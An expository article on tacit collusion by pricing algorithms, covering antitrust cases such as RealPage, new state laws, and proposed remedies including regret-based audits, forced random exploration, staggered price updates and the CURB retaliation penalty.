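Cartels rarely leave a written contract, so US courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices plus other evidence that tends to rule out independent action. This other evidence, which lawyers call *plus factors*, includes private meetings between rivals, exchanges of price plans, and conduct that would make no sense for a firm unless it knew its rivals would do the same.

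Naive sellers do not meet or exchange plans. Their conduct can look irrational, because each could earn more by undercutting the other. But each seller's recorded profits are higher at the high price, so each firm can offer the innocent explanation that it followed its own data. That explanation would be much weaker if the owners had chosen their programs knowing that both would settle on the high price.

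Courts have also struggled to find a workable remedy for tacit collusion. In a 1988 case quoted by Hartline and colleagues, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. A naive bandit algorithm does not model those reactions, so such an order would not change how it sets prices.

### The cases so far

The best-known litigation concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used non-public information shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions. The department also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where landlords shared sensitive information. Independent bandit learners exchange no information and have no built-in features that limit price cuts.

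The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using other owners' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limit on daily changes in recommended rents must be the same for increases and decreases. The software may still use publicly advertised rents and a landlord's own records, so a program that learned only from its owner's results would comply. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), and a later Justice Department document refers to the judgment as entered.

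Renters brought separate class actions. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved their settlements with landlords in October 2026. The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling landlords deny wrongdoing, and the website does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

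Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has let a group of state attorneys general proceed with claims against RealPage and three landlords. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general in the Tennessee litigation can seek fines and injunctions, but that the renters' settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their states' residents.

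In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a similar lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels, holding that the plaintiffs' allegations were enough for the case to proceed. According to Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knew that their competitors did so too, and nearly always followed its recommendations. This theory depends largely on the shared data and the hotels' knowledge that their rivals were sharing theirs.

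The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. *The ghost cartel* (Candelon, 2026) describes the Commission's case against Amazon over a pricing tool called Project Nessie. The Commission alleges that the tool raised prices where it expected rivals to follow, and earned Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon disputes this and says it stopped using the tool years ago. Nessie was designed to anticipate rivals, which a naive bandit does not do, so to act against a firm that uses a naive bandit, the Commission would have to argue that using a program with a statistical flaw is itself unfair.

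### Newer rules

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that uses competitor data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes lawsuits easier to start, but the plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy or the coercion.

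Two sellers that bought the same UCB program would fall outside this definition, since the program uses no competitor data. Sellers whose shared software used rivals' posted prices could fall within it, because the definition also covers public data. But they would break this law only if they also conspired or coerced someone.

New York's 2025 law on residential rents goes further by prohibiting landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from two or more owners. A landlord's own bandit program does not pool data, so this law does not cover it either.

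Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, just as it is for an employee's conduct. A cartel therefore cannot blame its software, but the rule does not turn independent learning into a concerted practice.

The supplier of a naive program may face more legal risk than the sellers that use it. Hartline and colleagues, citing Harrington, say that current law prohibits a third party from coordinating sellers on an algorithm known to produce supra-competitive prices. A vendor that had tested its UCB program against a copy of itself would know that the program produces such prices.

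### Inspecting the program

Harrington has suggested that authorities could read a pricing program's code or run it on test inputs, and prohibit programs with certain properties. Hartline and colleagues object that the code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour. Firms could also hide collusive behaviour from the tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

Naive collusion presents a different difficulty, because the program is simple and contains nothing hidden. Suppose an inspector tests a UCB seller against a rival that always prices high. The seller soon learns that the low price earns more, and undercuts the rival. Against a rival that always prices low, it also learns to price low. The program looks competitive in both tests, so the inspector would have to run it against a similar learner to see the problem.

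*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording what two frozen programs would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. The results form a map from each pair of prices to the next. In a collusive map, most paths pass through a punishment state with low prices before returning to the high price. In a competitive map, prices tend to return directly to their usual level. The method requires no data on demand or costs. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, three measures of this structure had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the Nash level.

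This method tests for punishment, so it misses naive sellers. Two frozen UCB sellers that rank the high price first would charge it whatever happened in the previous round. All paths in their map lead directly to "both high", and the map has the same shape as that of two sellers that always price low. The measures don't take the prices into account, so they are the same for both pairs.

### An audit based on regret

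Hartline and colleagues propose a test that requires no evidence of an agreement or a punishment. An auditor uses one seller's records to estimate that seller's swap (or calibrated) regret, which is how much the seller could have gained by replacing some of its prices with others. A seller with low regret passes, whatever its rivals do.

External regret would be too lenient. In one of their examples, a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

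For every round, the seller must record the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability it gave to each possible price. The audit then has four steps.

1. Estimate sales at every price in the way EXP3 estimates payoffs: divide actual sales by the probability of choosing the price charged, and record 0 for every other price.
2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised its profit most, and add up the gains.
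3. Repeat the calculation for every unit cost the auditor considers plausible, and keep the lowest result. This is the seller's *plausible calibrated regret*.
4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret.

With a unit cost of c, the estimated regret per round in step 2 is

R(c) = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) · [(q − c) · x_t(q) − (p − c) · x_t(p)],

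where π_t(p) is the probability of charging p in round t and x_t(p) is the estimated sales at that price.

The auditor does not need to know the seller's exact cost or see its code. Hartline points out that the test catches both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn strategies such as tit-for-tat. An authority could therefore use it without deciding whether naive collusion counts as collusion. Sellers that merely price badly also fail the test, which *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* considers acceptable because good pricing programs are easy to obtain.

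### How much data the audit needs

Suppose a seller has k prices, the highest of which is p_max, and charges each with probability at least π in every round. The audit is accurate with probability 1 − α after

2 ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

rounds. With two prices of at most 1, a minimum probability of 0.05, a target of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 7.2 million rounds. A seller that changed its price every minute would need almost 14 years. With ten prices and a minimum probability of 0.01, the figure is 6.8 billion rounds.

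The error margin in step 4 comes from the same formula as these figures, and the estimated regret cannot be negative. A seller that explores only at the minimum rate therefore needs at least a quarter of this data to pass, however competitive it is, so the figures are not just cautious upper limits.

In the simulation in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the margin would be too large for any seller to pass the full test. The sellers have 19 prices and explore in 1 per cent of a million rounds. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin would be about 150 per round, although no seller can earn as much as 1. The paper leaves out the margin and compares the estimated regret alone with a threshold. It lists the amount of data required as a limitation, and recommends the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

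### Auditing the two UCB sellers

The two firms in the earlier example have no costs, and each can charge $2 or $0.50. Each sells 0.5 units if both charge $2 and 1.25 units if both charge $0.50. If only one charges $0.50, it sells 2.5 units.

A UCB seller chooses one price with certainty, so the other has probability 0 and the records contain no information about it. The 2024 audit requires every price to have a positive probability in every round, so any deterministic seller fails it, whether or not it competes.

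The refined audit accepts such records but fills the gaps with the assumptions least favourable to the seller. Raising a price cannot increase sales, so sales at an untried price are at most what the seller sold at a lower price. If the records contain no such price, the auditor assumes the seller would have won the whole market.

| Both sellers charge | True regret per round | Regret under the refined audit |
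|---|---|---|
| **$2** | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| **$0.50** | None | $1.875 |

The competing sellers look much worse to the auditor than the colluding ones. Each competing seller sells 1.25 units at $0.50, and the auditor cannot rule out that it would have sold as many at $2. This is intentional, because the seller must show that it competes, and a deterministic seller cannot do so from its own records.

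Uncertainty about costs makes the comparison worse. If the sellers had a unit cost of $0.125, undercutting would gain them nothing. An auditor who considers that cost plausible would find no regret in the sellers that charge $2, but still $1.875 of regret in those that charge $0.50.

The paper's simulation has the same problem. Two Q-learners settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. At the first seller's true cost of 0.10, its estimated regret was 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate was 0.003, so an auditor who could not rule out that cost would have passed the seller. The paper suggests investigating costs separately or requiring software suppliers to record the costs that sellers enter.

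Some sellers may not have records of their probabilities of charging each price. The refined paper shows that the auditor can estimate these from how often the seller charged each price, provided the true probabilities change slowly. A UCB seller's probabilities jump between 0 and 1. Two identical UCB sellers charge $0.50 only occasionally and always together, so their records show a profit of $0.625 when they charge $0.50 and $1 when they charge $2. An auditor who treated those low prices as random experiments would pass both sellers. It is an open question how to check from the data that the probabilities change slowly.

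Hartline and colleagues propose adding random prices to any program that does not explore enough. Suppose each UCB seller picks a random price in 10 per cent of rounds and otherwise charges $2. Charging $0.50 then earns $1.22 on average, while charging $2 earns $0.95. Given enough data and an accurate cost, the auditor will detect the collusion. The same difference appears in the sellers' data, so they may stop colluding on their own.

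As with EXP3, this works only if the two sellers draw their random numbers independently. If they share a seed, each seller's records look fine separately, so the auditor has to compare the two sets. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove more generally that some profitable coordination cannot be detected by any test that uses only one seller's price history.

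### Comparing the remedies

An authority could also regulate how sellers learn, without waiting for an audit. The proposals target different causes of high prices.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban the use of rivals' prices** | Copying and most punishment | Naive collusion | Less accurate demand estimates |
| **Require constant random exploration** | Collusion between naive UCB sellers | Punishment, and cycles of high prices between Q-learners | Deliberate pricing mistakes |
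| **Stagger price updates** | Cycles between Q-learners without memory | Punishment by sellers that see current prices | Slower reactions to costs and demand |
| **Penalise retaliation (CURB)** | Punishment | Naive collusion | Less price matching |

A ban on using rivals' prices would stop a seller from copying a rival's price or responding directly to a price cut. But when demand is steady, a seller can still infer a rival's cut from its lost sales. The ban could also make naive collusion more likely. Wu and Zeevi showed that sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand estimates reach the Nash price, while those that leave them out often settle above it.

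Sellers subject to the ban could avoid this by experimenting constantly, but in Wu and Zeevi's example that would cost each seller about 3 per cent of its revenue. The RealPage judgment mostly avoids the problem because it restricts only non-public data.

An authority could address naive collusion more directly by requiring random exploration. It would have to require a constant rate, because exploration that gradually stops can make collusion more likely. Even at a constant rate, Banchio and Mantegazza's learners can keep returning to the high price together.

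Exploration can cost little when there are few prices. In the two-seller market described at the start, suppose both sellers normally charge the Nash price of 1.5625 but charge 2.083 in a random 5 per cent of rounds. A seller loses 0.27 in each round when only it charges the high price, which reduces its overall revenue by about 0.6 per cent. It gains slightly more than 0.27 when only its rival charges the high price. Buyers face an average price 1.7 per cent above the Nash price, compared with 33 per cent at the joint optimum. Exploration costs more with a long price list. If a seller has to charge each of 20 prices at least 1 per cent of the time, it chooses at random in a fifth of all rounds.

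Staggered updates prevent collusion between Q-learners without memory, but not between learners that see their rival's current price. Researchers have not shown that staggering prevents collusion between UCB sellers. Starting one UCB seller before the other did not reliably prevent it, but those sellers still updated at the same time once both were active. The authority would also have to avoid letting one seller permanently update faster than the other, since Brown and MacKay found that unequal speeds can raise prices.

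Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, change the learning rule itself. Their method, CURB, reduces a learner's reward when its behaviour depends on whether its rival has just deviated from the collusive price. The learner receives

profit − λ · D,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the total variation distance between the learner's price probabilities after a deviation and after cooperation. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a seller prices high 95 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5 per cent after a deviation, D is 0.9.

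Sivachandran and Paleja prove that CURB, with a large enough penalty, prevents two Q-learners from settling on an equilibrium in which the threat of punishment sustains high prices. CURB also pushes the learners towards competitive prices, though without such a guarantee. In simulations, it substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners, whether they chose prices or quantities.

Two naive UCB sellers would never pay the penalty. Neither reacts to the other's last price, so D is 0 and both can keep charging the high price. But a competing seller would pay if it lowered its price because a rival's cut had changed its best response, so buyers could lose some legitimate price matching. Firms would also have little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, since it removes a source of profit.

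An authority could instead require every program to have low regret, and let firms choose how to achieve it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes a 2023 proposal by Chassang and Ortner for a "pricing wrapper", a second program that monitors the first and ensures that the two together have a no-regret property. Low external regret is not enough to prevent high prices. The same paper constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a substantial share of rounds, while both sellers have vanishing external regret. Requiring low swap regret from both would rule this out.
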